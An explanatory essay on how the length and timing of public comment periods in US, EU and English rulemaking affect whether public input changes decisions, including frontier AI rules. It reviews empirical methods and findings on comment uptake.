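# How comment periods and timing shape whether public input changes technology decisions

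## How a public comment period works

A public comment period is a set time during which a government body invites anyone to comment in writing on a decision it is preparing. Governments hold comment periods on pollution limits, runways, telecoms rules and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Officials publish anything from a list of questions to a full draft, set a deadline, and read the comments they receive. Only some officials are legally required to respond.

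People disagree about what comment periods are for. In *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, a Regulatory Transparency Project panel discussion, Reeve Bull described two purposes. Comments can give officials information they lack, and they can give people a say over rules that unelected staff write. Bull, then research director of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, thought agencies mostly value the information, while the public tends to treat a comment as something like a vote. Timing should matter for both purposes. A fact about how a factory runs is more useful to an analyst who has not finished the cost estimate, and a minister can give way to an objection more easily before announcing the policy than after.

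### From staff draft to final rule

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out a procedure called notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments, considers them and issues a final rule with its reasons.

Agencies spend years on studies, planning and talks with experts and affected groups before publishing a proposed rule, according to Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*, a teaching text for law students. Sometimes an agency also issues an advance notice to invite views before it has written a proposed rule. Outsiders can petition for a rule, and an agency that refuses must briefly say why.

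The same casebook reprints advice from Patricia Bailey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission from 1979 to 1988, on when to approach an agency. Staff units write the detailed analysis, someone condenses it, and senior officials read the summary. Bailey thought that superiors may reject a unit's argument but will not redo its work, so outsiders must get their data to the staff while they are writing. By the week a cabinet secretary decides, "it is just too late". This is one official's recollection, and it concerns lobbying in general more than written comments, but it describes one way timing could matter even if every official acts in good faith.

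To give input early, outsiders have to know that a rule is coming. The government is supposed to publish its list of planned rules, the Unified Agenda, twice a year. In August 2026 the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* reported that the spring 2025 edition came out months late and that no autumn 2025 or spring 2026 edition had followed.

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to send significant proposed rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the White House budget office, before publishing them for comment. Significant rules include those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more and some others, such as those that raise novel policy questions. The order limits each review to 90 days, with one extension of up to 30, and the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy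 group, has accused the office of exceeding that limit. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) reports that reviews typically take about two and a half months. A February 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) extended the system to independent regulatory agencies, whose rules had mostly not been subject to it. So by the time a major proposal is published, the agency has already defended the text to others in government, and a commenter who wants a large change is asking it to reopen what they agreed on.

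The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, usually as complete regulatory text with a long explanation. Susan Dudley, who chaired the panel and once ran the White House review office, pointed out that many other developed countries consult selected stakeholders and do not usually show everyone a complete draft. Comments go into a public online file. Most proposals draw a few dozen comments, or at most a couple of hundred, according to Steven Balla, a political scientist on the same panel. These comments tend to be long, substantive documents from companies and groups that deal with the agency regularly. The Federal Communications Commission's repeal of its net neutrality rule drew 22 million comments, an extreme outlier.

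After the deadline, agency staff sort the comments, decide what to change and draft replies. A significant rule goes back to the White House for another review. The agency then publishes the final text with its reasons, which in practice include a response to commenters' significant points.

Courts allow a final rule to differ from the proposal if it is a "logical outgrowth" of what the agency proposed, a test that a federal appeals court devised in 1974. Otherwise, the agency must hold another round of comment. The test protects people who could not have foreseen a provision and so had no reason to comment on it. It also gives officials a reason to prefer small changes, because they must hold a second comment period if a commenter persuades them to start afresh.

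Finally, someone harmed by the rule can sue, and a court may set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary or capricious". Under a stricter version of that test, known as hard look review, courts have quite often sent rules back because the agency failed to respond adequately to comments. ACUS's *Improving the Environment for Agency Rulemaking* (1993) acknowledged this but criticized some courts for asking too much. The threat of a lawsuit is a major reason agencies read comments carefully. It pushes them to respond to comments, but an agency can often keep its policy by writing a better response.

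The Act lets agencies skip the comment stage for "good cause", and some then issue an interim final rule and take comments only after adopting it. Opponents can challenge that choice in court, as the Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (2012) explains. The present administration has relied on the exception. A budget office memo, summarised in the National Law Review, directs agencies to forgo notice and comment when they repeal regulations they consider "facially unlawful", on the theory that public comment adds nothing to a purely legal question. The memo also sets presumptive White House review limits of 28 or 14 days for deregulatory actions, so repeals now move through the calendar above faster than new rules.

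### How many days

The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum length for the comment period, though some other statutes set one for particular kinds of rule. The Act requires agencies to give people an opportunity to take part, and a court can find a very short period inadequate. In December 1993 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) asked Congress to add a 30-day minimum to the Act, with an exception for good cause. ACUS hoped this would spare agencies from having to justify periods of 30 days or more. Congress has not made the change.

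The better-known figure of 60 days comes from presidents. Under Executive Order 12866, the comment period should in most cases be at least 60 days. President Obama repeated the norm in slightly softer words in Executive Order 13563, under which the period "should generally be at least 60 days", to the extent feasible and lawful (Federal Register, 2011). Commenters cannot enforce either order in court. ACUS then matched the presidents' figure in *Rulemaking Comments* (2011), which recommends at least 60 days for significant rules and 30 for the rest, with an explanation whenever an agency sets a shorter period.

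This is still the position in late 2026. Presidents have amended Order 12866 several times, but it remains in use. The budget office's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* (2026) lists a proposed rule on fees for foreign students' work training that arrived for review under the order on 20 August. Habit and supervision probably keep the lower figure in place more than law does. According to the minutes of a 2011 ACUS committee meeting, Dudley said that the budget office is often reluctant to let agencies set comment periods shorter than 30 days.

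The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, sets standard comment periods in its Better Regulation rules. Public questionnaires usually stay open for 12 weeks. Calls for evidence, which are short documents that describe a planned initiative and ask for views, commonly run for four weeks. The Commission's 2021 guidelines also gave the public four weeks to comment on drafts of the technical acts that fill in the details of EU laws, and eight weeks to comment on legislative proposals the Commission had already adopted and sent to the Parliament and Council.

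In April 2026 the Commission loosened this system. Under the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), officials may cut the 12 weeks by up to six when they run other consultations on the same initiative. They will try to leave the main holidays out of the count, and to consult the general public only once per initiative, through either a questionnaire or a call for evidence. The choice between the two may matter more than the cut of up to six weeks, since using a four-week call instead of a 12-week questionnaire removes eight weeks. The Commission applied the new approach immediately, before changing the detailed guidelines. Its call for evidence on the reform itself ran from 7 January to 4 February, as Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier* (2026) reported, and brought in 288 submissions,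 including 100 from business associations and 29 from EU citizens.

The Commission promises a call for evidence "in principle" for urgent proposals, but the Commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive it in exceptional cases. In its defence, the Commission says it will separate real urgency from convenience and publish its reasons for each waiver. It also says that respondents complained of overlapping and repetitive consultations. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By Invitation Only*, a Transparency International EU study of corporate lobbying, object that the revision leaves exemptions to one Commissioner's discretion and sets no balance or transparency requirements for consultations with selected groups. The objection has some force because the grounds for urgency include "political context", which a Commissioner could interpret broadly.

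### The Gunning principles

English law takes another route and fixes no number of days. In 1985 the High Court heard a challenge to school closures in the London borough of Brent, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, and adopted four tests of a fair consultation. The Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. A public body should:

1. consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage;
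2. give sufficient reasons for the proposals, so that people can consider them and respond intelligently;
3. allow adequate time for that consideration and response;
4. take the responses into account conscientiously before it decides.

Compared with the English rules, the American procedure is strong on requiring agencies to give reasons and consider responses, but it does little to ensure that the public is consulted while a proposal is still at a formative stage. An agency can work privately for years, publish a nearly finished text and still comply with the Administrative Procedure Act, as long as it keeps an open mind about the comments. English judges can ask whether decision-makers had made up their minds before the consultation opened. However, the English requirement of "adequate" time doesn't set a safe minimum that councils can plan around, and respondents who feel rushed may learn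 whether they had enough time only when a judge rules on it.

### Duties to answer, and their absence

Commenters often cannot tell from an invitation whether anyone must reply. In US notice and comment, the agency must by law consider relevant comments and explain its rule, and a court can enforce both duties. A request for information is an open call for views that need not lead to a rule. It carries no general duty to answer, so an agency can collect thousands of replies and publish nothing. The same is largely true of advance notices until a proposed rule follows. Guidance documents and policy statements are also exempt from the comment requirement, although opponents sometimes persuade a court that a guidance document was really a rule and needed comment. If an agency ignores a company's good argument about a proposed rule, the company can cite the lack of a response in a lawsuit against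 the final rule, but it generally has no grounds to sue if it made the argument in reply to a request for information.

The EU treaties oblige the Commission to consult widely before it proposes legislation, but the Commission's own guidelines set the windows and formats. A critique in Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, warns that the April changes risk making this treaty duty discretionary. In England, a body that consults when no statute requires it to is still legally bound to do so properly.

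"Voluntary" means different things in different places, and the label does not determine whether comments will have influence. Officials who want information may use comments they had no duty to read, so the legal duty matters most when they would rather not read them.

### Which frontier AI rules have a comment period

Frontier AI rules are the laws, regulations, codes and standards aimed at developers of the most capable general-purpose models. As of December 2026, few of them go through anything like notice and comment.

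State legislatures passed statutes such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. People can write to lawmakers and testify at hearings, but lawmakers don't have to give them a reasoned reply. There is a comment period only if the statute authorizes a state agency to write regulations, which then go through the state's own version of the procedure. Congress has enacted no general statute on frontier models for a federal agency to implement. Companies and governments arrange voluntary commitments between themselves and take public comment only if they choose to.

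In the EU, the Commission took public feedback on its proposal for the AI Act, and it normally opens drafts of the technical acts under that law to comment. The code of practice for general-purpose AI had its own rounds of drafting and feedback. European standards organisations write technical standards for AI in committees, and the public sees a draft through national standards bodies at a fairly late stage. Most of this standards work concerns high-risk uses of AI more than frontier models, but access to it is already in dispute. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman pressed the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

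### Four timing variables

Two consultations with the same legal status can still differ in timing in four ways. People often fail to distinguish between these when they complain that a consultation came "too late".

The length of a comment period is the number of days between its opening and its deadline. It is the easiest aspect of timing to measure and the one official norms mostly address.

Officials can issue an advance notice to seek public views before they draft a text, or publish a proposed rule to seek them afterward. Environmental reviewers usually ask at both points.

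Pre-commitment is any step, before or during the consultation, that makes one outcome hard to abandon, such as announcing a preference, signing a contract or putting a rule into force. Legislatures can also create it. Congress has sometimes backed a deadline with a "hammer," a provision that puts a proposed rule into effect automatically if the agency is late. In 1993, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) objected that a policy could then become law without any public discussion.

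When the decision date is fixed in advance, a longer comment period leaves officials less time between the close of comments and the decision. An agency that must issue a rule in 120 days and gives commenters 90 of them has 30 days left to read the comments, change the text, write the replies and get the rule through White House review.

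## How to tell whether comments changed a decision

Researchers need a way to tell whether comments changed a decision before they can say whether a longer or earlier comment period makes a difference. Yackee (2018) points out in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* that American law gives people a right to take part in rulemaking but not to influence it.

The outcome to measure is uptake, meaning a change in the decision that matches what a commenter asked for and that an observer can reasonably trace to the comment. Researchers can check for a match by reading documents. Tracing the change to the comment is much harder because they must work out what officials would have done if nobody had commented.

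### Comparing the proposed and final text

The simplest method is to compare the proposed rule with the final one and count the differences. Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, did this for 954 pairs of US rules from 2016 to 2026. Leahey used software to break each rule into obligations, defined as sentences stating what someone must, must not or may do, and to look for each proposed obligation in the final text. Only 32% survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 reappeared in modified form, and the final rules contained about 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposal. Leahey concludes that notice and comment filters obligations more than it edits them line by line. Survival ranged from 57% at the Treasury to 19% at the Interior Department.

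Leahey acknowledges that the software compares wording, not meaning. If an agency heavily rewrites a sentence but keeps the duty, the software records one obligation removed and probably another added. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, got very different results when they matched obligations by similarity of meaning, as estimated by a language model, in a set of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings. They found that 46% survived unchanged, 48% survived in modified form, and only 1.6% vanished. Their sample covers one agency and leans towards rules that attracted a lot of attention, but I doubt that explains most of such a large gap.

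Even when the software pairs the right sentences, it can be wrong about how much a change matters. Fan and Yao checked 150 pairs by hand, asking whether a regulated party would have to behave differently under the final wording. The software's labels of "editorial" or "substantive" matched theirs barely more than chance would produce (a kappa score of 0.137, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It had labelled 58 of the most heavily discussed obligations as merely edited, but only 15 remained in that group after the hand check. This happens because changing one number in a sentence, such as cutting a waiting period from 120 days to 90, can matter a good deal to whoever has to wait.

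Text comparison alone also ignores the comments. Fan and Yao therefore matched 70,075 comments to the obligations they discussed, and found that commenters had addressed only 684 of 12,243 proposed obligations, or 5.6%. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed and 51.5% of the rest. This difference became smaller and statistically inconclusive when they compared obligations within the same rule, so it is not clear evidence of influence. The EPA revised roughly 6,300 obligations in all, so even if it revised all 684 that commenters addressed, nearly nine in ten revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

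The 5.6% figure is probably too low. More than half of all EPA comments consist only of an attached file, and Fan and Yao could include only 1,634 of these, so their sample has too few of the long technical letters that companies tend to send. A comment attacking a definition can also lead to changes in dozens of obligations it never mentions. But the EPA changed about half of the obligations that drew little or no comment, so a researcher who attributed every change to comments would greatly overstate their influence.

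### Checking each request

A second method is to record what commenters asked for and whether the agency agreed. *When Will They Listen?* (Shapiro, 2013) used this method on 12 US rules with large economic effects, published between late 2008 and late 2011, which drew an average of 1,126 comments each. Two research assistants coded 708 issues from the rules' preambles, where agencies answer comments issue by issue. Agencies agreed with commenters on 42% of the issues, but the rate varied with the kind of request.

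| What commenters raised | Issues with a clear response | Agency agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the wording | 149 | 54% |
| Make the rule less strict | 202 | 41% |
| Make the rule stricter | 268 | 35% |
| An economic concern | 341 | 29% |
| A legal objection | 42 | 14% |

The economic and legal categories overlap with the others. Agencies agreed with 38% of requests for substantive changes, counting requests for stricter and looser rules together. Shapiro describes the overall 42% agreement rate as changes, but agencies altered nothing in 9% of the cases where they agreed, because the draft already covered the point or the statute forbade the change. About 38% of issues therefore led to new text.

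Legal objections did worst, although Shapiro had expected the threat of a lawsuit to help them. Agencies had presumably checked the law before publishing, and they defended their position at length, writing 552 words on average when they rejected a legal point, against 207 for other points. Commenters may also not have expected to win at this stage. A legal comment that doesn't change the final rule can still help to overturn it later. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, coded 300 comments on financial rules and found that 80% only supplied information. Threats were rare, but nearly every organisation that later sued had commented first.

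The method also misses some of the biggest victories. If a legal objection convinces an agency that it has no power to act, the agency withdraws the proposal and never writes a final preamble to code. Studying only final rules could therefore distort comparisons between groups, making small investors, for example, look less influential than they may be. In *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker analysed more than 65,000 letters on 417 proposals from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Small investors' views matched adopted provisions slightly less often than other commenters' views did, but were about 7 percentage points more likely to match the outcome when the SEC dropped a provision.

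Another problem with relying on preambles is that the agency, which has an interest in appearing responsive, decides how to group the comments and describe its own response. The count also gives a reworded definition the same weight as an abandoned pollution limit. Shapiro left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments because coding them would have taken too long, so the 42% does not cover the most contested cases.

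Studies that consider who requested a change often find that business has an advantage. *A Bias towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and that their influence grew as business's share of the comments rose. Most of the rules were of low or moderate public interest. But Shapiro cites an earlier study of 11 rules in which a commenter's identity made no difference, and another that found little business advantage at the SEC.

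### Following the citations

Preambles often cite individual letters, so researchers can link particular commenters to particular changes. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comments that Count* for 6,621 letters on 25 SEC corporate governance rules. They used a language model, and checked its output by hand, to find 49 material changes between the proposed and final rules. They also classified each letter as favouring company managers, favouring shareholders or neutral. When the SEC cited a letter in discussing a change, the letter gained a point if the change matched its position and lost one if the change went against it.

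One of these rules covered executives' plans to trade their own company's shares. The SEC proposed a 120-day wait before trading could start. Chevron, FedEx and the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that this was too long, while the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, was among those supporting a longer wait. The final rule cut the basic wait to 90 days, though it could still run to 120 depending on when the company reported its earnings. Under the scoring system, the companies each gained a point and the AFL-CIO lost one.

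Letters from listed companies averaged 0.24 on this scale, or about one net win for every four letters, while letters from academics averaged −0.10. Among letters on the same rule, the gap was 0.354. The SEC cited about 61% of the companies' letters and under 7% of those from individuals. Companies kept their advantage when Du and colleagues controlled for the letters' length and sophistication, which suggests that who writes a letter matters.

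Part of that gap may come from the scoring. Of the 49 changes, 28 favoured managers and 13 favoured shareholders, so a group that nearly always asks for lighter rules will score points whenever the SEC softens a proposal, whatever the SEC's reason. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a citation doesn't prove influence either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports Love's finding that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

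Share prices offer evidence that doesn't depend on how an agency describes its own actions. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, studied lobbying through changes in firms' share prices in the hours after rule announcements. This method works only for commenters that are publicly traded companies, so it cannot show what residents or charities gained.

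### Asking officials

Only officials can say directly why they changed something. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former EPA regulators in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Interviews can also reveal influence that doesn't show in the text, such as a comment that stopped an agency from making a change.

Insiders' accounts are hard to rely on, partly because they conflict. Shapiro quotes a former EPA general counsel who compared the comment process to "Kabuki theater", but also reports that Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House review office from 2009 to 2012, considered comments critically important. Both may have described their own experience accurately. Officials also have reason to say that they listened, and years later they may not remember whether an idea came from a letter, a meeting or a colleague.

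### Changes that comments did not cause

Agencies revise rules for many reasons besides comments. Yackee reports that the text of highly contentious rules changed by 18% on average during the second White House review between 2005 and 2011. Interest groups had lobbied the White House reviewers on these rules, so some may have obtained through meetings what they had failed to obtain through comments. Fan and Yao also list technical second thoughts, statutory deadlines and the risk of litigation as reasons for revision.

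Shapiro raises the possibility that, for high-profile rules, an agency may also propose more than it wants so that it can make concessions later. This affects how to interpret one of the best-known results in the field. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) reports that in 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, changes after the proposal were four times as likely to favour business as to favour anyone else. If the EPA proposed more than it wanted because it expected industry pressure, some of those changes brought the rule back to what the agency had originally wanted.

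Du and colleagues answer this suspicion with stock market evidence. They argue that if investors had expected the SEC to soften its proposals anyway, share prices would not have moved much when the final rule came out. But companies whose letters the SEC cited for a management-friendly change lost about 0.7% against the market over three days, while other companies that had sent management-friendly letters gained about 0.7%. This is decent evidence that investors did not know what was coming. It does not rule out planned concessions, because prices would have moved the same way if the SEC had planned them without telling anyone.

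Anticipation causes the opposite error, because an agency that expects an objection may deal with it before publishing the draft, and then the objectors have influenced the rule without any visible change. Libgober, in *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (2020), treats the proposal as a strategic choice. Judge-Lord's dissertation appendix *Formalizing the Theory* sets out an earlier version of the model. Policy is a point on a line, and the agency's favourite point is 0. The agency also cares about outside groups, but it has to guess what they want until they comment. With a single group whose favourite point is p, the agency picks the policy x that minimizes a₀x² + a₁(x − p)², where a₀ and a₁ are the weights it gives to itself and to the group. This gives x = a₁p / (a₀ + a₁).

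Suppose the weights are equal, so the agency sets policy halfway between 0 and the group's preferred point, which is 10. If the agency guesses that this point is 8, it drafts a rule at 4. The group comments, the agency learns the correct figure, and the final rule moves to 5. The group's loss, measured as the squared distance between the rule and its preferred point, falls from 36 to 25, so commenting is worthwhile if the burden of commenting is less than 11 on the same scale. If the agency guesses correctly, it drafts the rule at 5 and the group has no reason to comment. The final policy is the same in both cases, but a researcher would find uptake only in the first.

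Judge-Lord objects that in this simple version groups comment only when they will succeed, so every rule that receives comments should change, but many don't. Groups may misjudge how much the agency cares about them, or they may comment to please their members or to keep the option of suing. Some evidence does fit anticipation. Judge-Lord reports in the dissertation's *Conclusion* that where a draft had already addressed environmental justice, rules with more comments were less likely to change. But agencies that had already made up their minds would produce the same pattern.

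### One invented rule, three answers

In this hypothetical example, an aviation agency proposes five requirements for delivery drones. The last column of the table gives the real reason for each outcome, which researchers would not normally know.

| Draft requirement | Final rule | What commenters asked for | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep flight logs for five years | Two years | Manufacturers wanted two | Their cost data convinced staff |
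| Report crashes within 24 hours | 72 hours | Manufacturers wanted 72 | The agency had always planned to settle on 72 |
| Fit a parachute | Removed | Nothing | White House reviewers objected to the cost |
| Appoint a safety officer | Same duty, new wording | Nothing | A lawyer tidied the sentence |
| Stay 60 metres above homes | Unchanged | Residents wanted 120 | Staff had raised it from 30 before publication, expecting complaints |

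A pilot also asks the agency to define "home", which it does, and residents ask for a ban on night flights, which it refuses.

One researcher compares the wording of the five requirements and finds that four (80%) changed. A second checks five requests and finds that the agency granted three (60%). A third traces citations for only the three material changes: the logs, the crash reports and the parachute. The agency cites the manufacturers' letter as supporting the first two changes and the residents' letter as opposing them, so the manufacturers score +2 and the residents −2.

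Comments changed two things, the logs and the definition. The manufacturers' second win required no concession from the agency. The residents have the lowest score, but the agency doubled the minimum height because it expected them to complain. The prospect of a comment period may therefore have led to that change, even though no actual comment did.

### Isolating the effect of timing

Even with a perfect measure of uptake, comparing rules with short and long comment periods could give the wrong answer because of confounding, which occurs when a third factor affects both the timing and the outcome. Controversy is the most obvious such factor. Potter's research, discussed in Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies facing pressure from interest groups set short comment periods. If agencies also concede less on those rules, short periods will seem to reduce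 the influence of comments even if their length has no effect. Confounding could also make long periods look ineffective, for example if an agency allowed extra time on a major rule it had already negotiated with the main interested parties, and then changed very little.

Judge-Lord's chapter *Policy Influence* notes that whether groups mobilise is correlated with how likely they think they are to succeed. If a rule had many comments and many changes, groups may therefore have commented because they could already see it was open to change.

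Fan and Yao dealt with some of these problems by comparing obligations within the same rule, where the agency, the politics and the subject are the same. That approach rarely works for studying timing, because every obligation in a rule normally has the same comment period unless the agency reopens comments on only part of the proposal.

A convincing study would need to compare similar rules whose comment periods differ for reasons unrelated to controversy. For example, a statute might require 60 days for one class of routine rules and leave a similar class at 30, or a technical failure might close a comment website for a week. A general change in official norms would help less if officials could choose which rules to apply it to. Ideally, an agency would randomly assign routine rules comment periods of 30 or 60 days, which the Administrative Procedure Act would generally allow.

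The study would also have to be larger than most of those above. Suppose a longer period raised agreement with substantive requests from Shapiro's 38% to 48%. If every request were independent, researchers would need about 380 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. But requests on the same rule tend to succeed or fail together. Shapiro's rules had 59 issues each on average, and if outcomes on the same rule had a correlation of even 0.1, researchers would need about 44 rules in each group. They would also have to include withdrawn proposals and get the agency's drafts from before publication, to separate real concessions from changes the agency had already planned.

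## How much the length of the window matters

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of a longer comment period on whether public input changes a decision. Researchers have measured how long comment periods are and studied why agencies choose those lengths, and judges have ruled on when a period is too short. Their work suggests when extra days could change a decision, but not how often they do.

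### What commenters do with extra days

A large company usually needs time to comment on a proposed rule because its engineers and lawyers have to work out what the rule would cost, departments have to agree on a position, and someone senior has to approve the letter. Balla (2011), in *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations*, a report for ACUS, notes that large organisations may need time to coordinate a response and to authorise spending on research. Membership groups often have to consult their members too.

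More time also makes it easier to organise a mass comment campaign, as Potter (2014) points out in *Writing the Rules of the Game*, a dissertation on how agencies manage rulemaking. Judge-Lord's chapter *Public Pressure* found that 100 organisations had mobilised over 80% of public comments. So when a longer period brings in thousands more commenters, many of them probably come through groups that were already watching the agency.

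People who don't read the Federal Register hear about a proposal late or never. Suppose a trade association sees a proposed rule on the day it appears, and a small clinic hears about it 20 days later. Extending the comment period from 30 days to 60 doubles the association's time to respond but quadruples the clinic's, from 10 days to 40.

An extra month to comment may still give a clinic less added influence than an association. The clinic can use the time to write a letter it would otherwise not have sent, while the association can commission an economic study. Former EPA officials said they valued data, so a longer period could bring in a wider range of commenters and still help the best-funded ones most. Fan and Yao argue that inequality in EPA rulemaking arises before the agency responds to anyone. If they are right, a longer period will reduce that inequality only by changing who submits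 detailed comments.

Some commenters are short of staff more than time, so another 30 days would not help them much. *How Long Is Long Enough?* (Layne 2025), a note in the George Washington Law Review, reports that small and medium-sized investment advisers told SEC commissioner Hester Peirce they were too busy complying with existing rules and preparing for new ones to read proposals, let alone comment on them.

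### How long comment periods are

Balla examined 1,298 notices and proposed rules published on 12 dates in 2010 and found 703 comment periods with a stated length. The mean length was about 39 days and the median was 32. About a third lasted roughly 30 days, a fifth lasted 60, and about a tenth lasted two weeks or less. Only 20 lasted 90 days or more. The federal energy regulator typically allowed about three weeks, but the EPA and the Department of Transportation seldom allowed less than 30 days.

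Members of an ACUS committee then asked whether agencies were giving the public less time to comment on the most important rules. Balla reanalyzed the sample and found, in *Brief Report on Economically Significant Rules and the Duration of Comment Periods* (2011), that economically significant actions had an average of 45.1 days, compared with 38.7 for the others, and seldom had less than 30. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample contained few economically significant actions, and their average was still about two weeks below the 60 days that presidents had asked for.

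Potter found a higher average than Balla. In a sample of 5,090 proposed rules from 24 agencies between 2000 and 2010, comment periods ranged from 6 to 211 days, with a mean of 58 and a most common length of 60. The two averages are not comparable, because Balla also counted notices that were not proposed rules. Potter's is the better guide to how long people have to comment on a proposed rule.

The average comment period also doesn't show how much commenters have to read at once. Layne reports that the SEC proposed 52 rules in the first two and a half years under Gary Gensler, who became its chair in 2021, while his two predecessors proposed 28 and 35. The average comment period in Gensler's first three years was 47 days, nearly a fifth shorter than before. These counts come from a financial industry association that opposed the pace, but the SEC's own inspector general also reported that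 staff worried about getting less feedback. If a firm's two specialists have to review four complex proposals at once, they have much less than 47 days to spend on each.

Balla nevertheless advised ACUS against a required minimum. Short periods were routine, and the experts he interviewed did not think they seriously harmed participation. Commenters could ask for an extension or talk to officials informally. A fixed minimum might delay simple rules for no benefit, and some interviewees feared agencies would respond by cutting back on other ways of consulting the public, such as reply periods.

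The weak point is Balla's sample of 15 interviewees, six of whom worked in government and another six of whom used to. He acknowledged that they could not represent regulated companies or advocates for health, safety and the environment, so we learn little from the interviews about the people most likely to run out of time. He suggested surveying commenters to test his advice. ACUS ultimately recommended its 60-day and 30-day norms without making either compulsory.

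### How agencies choose the length

Agencies have political reasons to care about the length of a comment period. Potter argues that an agency which has invested years in a proposal wants to protect it from Congress, whose members can block a rule or cut the agency's budget. A longer period gives the agency time to gather supporters, and politicians may hesitate to attack a rule with organised support. But it also gives opponents time to complain to Congress and delays the final rule.

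Potter tested this by estimating each agency's political leaning from its employees' campaign donations and measuring how far that was from the middle of Congress. The table shows the estimated effect of this distance and several other features on the length of the comment period. "Significant" rules here are those the White House reviewed.

| Feature of the proposed rule | All rules | Significant rules |
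|---|---|---|
| Longest regulatory text, compared with shortest | +18 days | +17 days |
| Agency furthest from Congress politically, compared with closest | +3.2 days | +5.2 days |
| Congress has set a deadline for the rule | −6.9 days | −7.4 days |
| A court has set a deadline for the rule | +5.8 days | No clear difference |
| Published in the last three months of a presidential term | −3.3 days | −4.6 days |

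Political distance has a small effect on the length of comment periods. Even between its two extremes, the difference is less than a week, while the length of the text makes a difference of two and a half weeks. Agencies seem to set longer periods mainly because there is more to read. Potter replies that agencies have to be subtle about political tactics, and that the length of the comment period is only one of several they can combine.

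Another tactic is to schedule the comment period during a congressional recess. Members of Congress spend recesses in their districts, and many of their staff take holidays then, so complaints about a rule are less likely to get a quick response. On average, 44% of the days in the comment periods Potter studied fell in a recess. The share was about 9.5 percentage points higher for the agencies furthest from Congress than for the closest, and nearly 11 points higher for significant rules. This result is less secure than the one on length. When Potter used experts' ratings of agencies instead of the donation-based measure, the effect on length held up, but the effect on recesses was no longer statistically significant.

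Potter's later research found that agencies under pressure from interest groups set shorter periods, which seems to contradict the dissertation. Both findings could be true. An agency that fears Congress needs allies and may give them time to organise, but if it fears the commenters themselves, it has good reason to shorten the period.

*Feasibility and Feedback*, a paper presented at a political science conference in April 2026, sets out a formal model in which agencies under presidential oversight choose a proposal's content and the length of its comment period together, as one strategic choice. It tests the model's predictions with a computational analysis of proposed rules and comments. If agencies do choose the two together, rules with short comment periods will also differ from rules with long ones in how ambitious they are.

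### Why longer periods can seem more influential

The length of a rule's text, like controversy, could distort a comparison of short and long comment periods. Potter found that agencies allow longer periods for longer texts, which contain more provisions to object to and more mistakes for officials to correct. Rules with 60-day periods could therefore change more than rules with 30-day periods even if the extra days had no effect.

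Deadlines set by Congress are an imperfect way around this problem. They shorten comment periods by about a week for reasons that may have little to do with the commenters, but they also leave officials less time to read comments and revise the text. If officials changed less under a deadline, nobody could tell whether commenters had too little time to write or officials had too little time to act on the comments.

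Existing studies come closer to showing that length affects who takes part than that it changes decisions. Potter reports that longer periods are associated with more comments from a wider range of interests, but agencies may allow more time for complex and controversial rules, which may also attract more comments. Officials may not adopt more suggestions when they receive more comments, since many may repeat points they have already heard. Potter also cites a survey of state officials in which more opportunities for public involvement were associated with greater perceived influence of the courts on rulemaking. Extra time may therefore help people prepare lawsuits even where it doesn't help them persuade the agency.

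Extra days can change a rule only if someone uses them to tell officials something they did not know or to create pressure they cannot ignore. That seems most likely when a proposal is complex and unexpected and affects people who are not already organised, and least likely when the same parties have recently argued about the same question.

### What American judges look for

The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period, so American judges have had to decide what an "opportunity to participate" requires. They have limited room to do so because the Supreme Court, in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), told lower courts not to impose procedures beyond those in the Act. Layne argues that judges may still review the length of a comment period because they are then interpreting the Act's own words.

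According to Layne, some courts use 30 days as a baseline, while others ask whether the public had a meaningful opportunity to comment, which depends on the rule and the circumstances. In 2019 the Supreme Court referred in passing to the Act's 30-day minimum, although the Act sets none. One Texas judge accepted the 30-day baseline but thought that *Vermont Yankee* prevented him from asking whether the opportunity was meaningful. Layne considers this inconsistent, since both tests interpret the same clause.

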